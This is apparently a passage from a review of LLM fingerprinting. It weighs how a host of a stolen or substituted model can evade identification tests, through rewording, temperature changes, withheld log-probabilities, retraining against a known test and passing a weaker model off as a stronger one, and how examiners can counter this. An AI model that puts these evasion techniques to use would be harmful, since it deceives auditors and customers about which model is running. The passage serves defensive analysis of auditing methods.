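Rewording replies could hide a model's style, but doing it well requires another capable model. Nasery and colleagues say that researchers have barely studied rewording as an attack on fingerprints. They leave it out of their own tests, arguing that a host with an equally good model has no need to steal one. That argument is weaker if the host's second model can edit adequately but cannot answer difficult questions. The available evidence is mixed for the host, and the style classifier of Sun, Yin and colleagues still recognized models after another model had rewritten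 their replies. Rewording offers little protection against tests that ask for a single word or number, unless the host changes the answer itself.

A host can also raise the temperature. Suppose a model answers 42 in 80% of replies and 47 in 20%. Doubling the temperature reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 1 to its square root, 2 to 1, so the shares become 67% and 33%. This change would affect a comparison of complete distributions but not a comparison of the most common answers. The examiner can also estimate the temperature and correct for it, as API-TAIL does. Nasery and colleagues cite earlier work in which raising the temperature to suppress inserted fingerprints made models significantly less useful.

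Hosts can defeat the tests based on token probabilities much more cheaply, by not returning log-probabilities at all.

### What the evader knows

A host can also retrain the model to evade a particular test. Hu and colleagues retrained derivatives of Llama-3-8B that LLMPrint had correctly detected, simulating evaders with three levels of knowledge.

| What the evader knows | Derivatives still detected |
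|---|---|
| The exact prompts and word pairs | 0% |
| The method, its settings and the opening request, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Only the general method | 96.7% |

In the middle row, an evader who didn't know the secret word pairs still escaped detection in five out of six cases, which is the opposite of the strong robustness Hu and colleagues describe. They call this level of knowledge unrealistically generous, but their paper prints the opening request and the settings. An examiner who follows the published method keeps only the word pairs secret, so the middle row may be the better guide to a real dispute. If the examiner also changes the request and the settings, the results should be closer to the last row.

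Hu and colleagues don't report how well the retrained models performed afterward, so the table doesn't show how much performance a host loses by evading identification. If the retraining ruined the models, the 0% and 16.7% would matter much less.

Besides hiding which model it runs, a host can train a weaker model to pass as a stronger one when customers' audits are limited, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) found in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. A customer would then see a match and wrongly conclude that the service was honest.

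### How examiners can respond

Keeping the questions secret helps only until they are first used, because the host can record every query. A court or an opposing expert would also need to see the questions to check the result. Natural questions are easy to replace, but Hu and colleagues needed about 60 hours on one graphics processor to make 300 LLMPrint prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model. The examiner should prepare several sets of questions and fix the decision rule before the first query, to avoid reporting only the most damning set.

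Sending more queries averages out random noise, but this helps some fingerprints much more than others. In Maho and colleagues' tests, going from 100 to 200 queries raised the detection rate from 79% to 92% for randomly chosen photographs, but only from 67% to 73% for IPGuard. More queries can't correct for a change that moves every answer in the same direction, or for a service that refuses every query. They are also easier for the host to notice. LLMPrint's text-only test takes 30,000 queries, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that rate limits could weaken it.

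An examiner can reduce errors by combining several methods, provided the methods fail independently. Suppose each of three methods has an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, and the examiner flags a model if at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are 89.6% and 0.7%. But if two of the methods use unnatural prompts and the host screens those prompts out, only one method can still flag the model, so the combined true positive rate falls to zero. Combining ProFLingo with RoFL would therefore add little protection, since both use unnatural prompts. The combined false positive rate can also be higher than calculated, because two strong models developed independently may resemble each other on several tests at once.

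A strict matching rule requires the reply to begin with the expected answer, so a host can defeat it by changing the first few words. A more lenient rule accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, or accepts a single keyword. Nasery and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since lenient rules are harder to evade but more likely to flag an unrelated model.

The lenient rule can produce many more false matches. Suppose the expected answer is a three-digit number and an unrelated model picks numbers uniformly at random. Under the strict rule, the chance of an accidental match is 0.1%. If the model writes 20 three-digit numbers and any of them counts, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. An examiner who sends ten such prompts and requires two matches would wrongly flag about 1 unrelated model in 63, compared with 1 in 22,000 under the strict rule. The examiner therefore has to measure the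 baseline again by applying the lenient rule to reference models.

Nasery and colleagues recommend fingerprint queries that look like ordinary messages, checks that don't depend on exact replies, and fingerprints that reveal nothing about one another. They say the rank-based test RUT lacks the weaknesses they exploited. But RUT has raised false alarms after small changes to the system prompt, so a test that resists evasion can still wrongly flag an honest host. Nasery and colleagues tested only chat models, not models that use tools or reason at length before answering.

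Cost also limits evasion. Cao and colleagues expect the contest between evaders and those trying to identify their models to continue until stealing and hiding a model takes more resources than training one from scratch. That point may come quickly for a small image classifier. But a large language model is so expensive to train that a host could spend heavily on concealment and still save money, and screening out unnatural prompts costs almost nothing by comparison.
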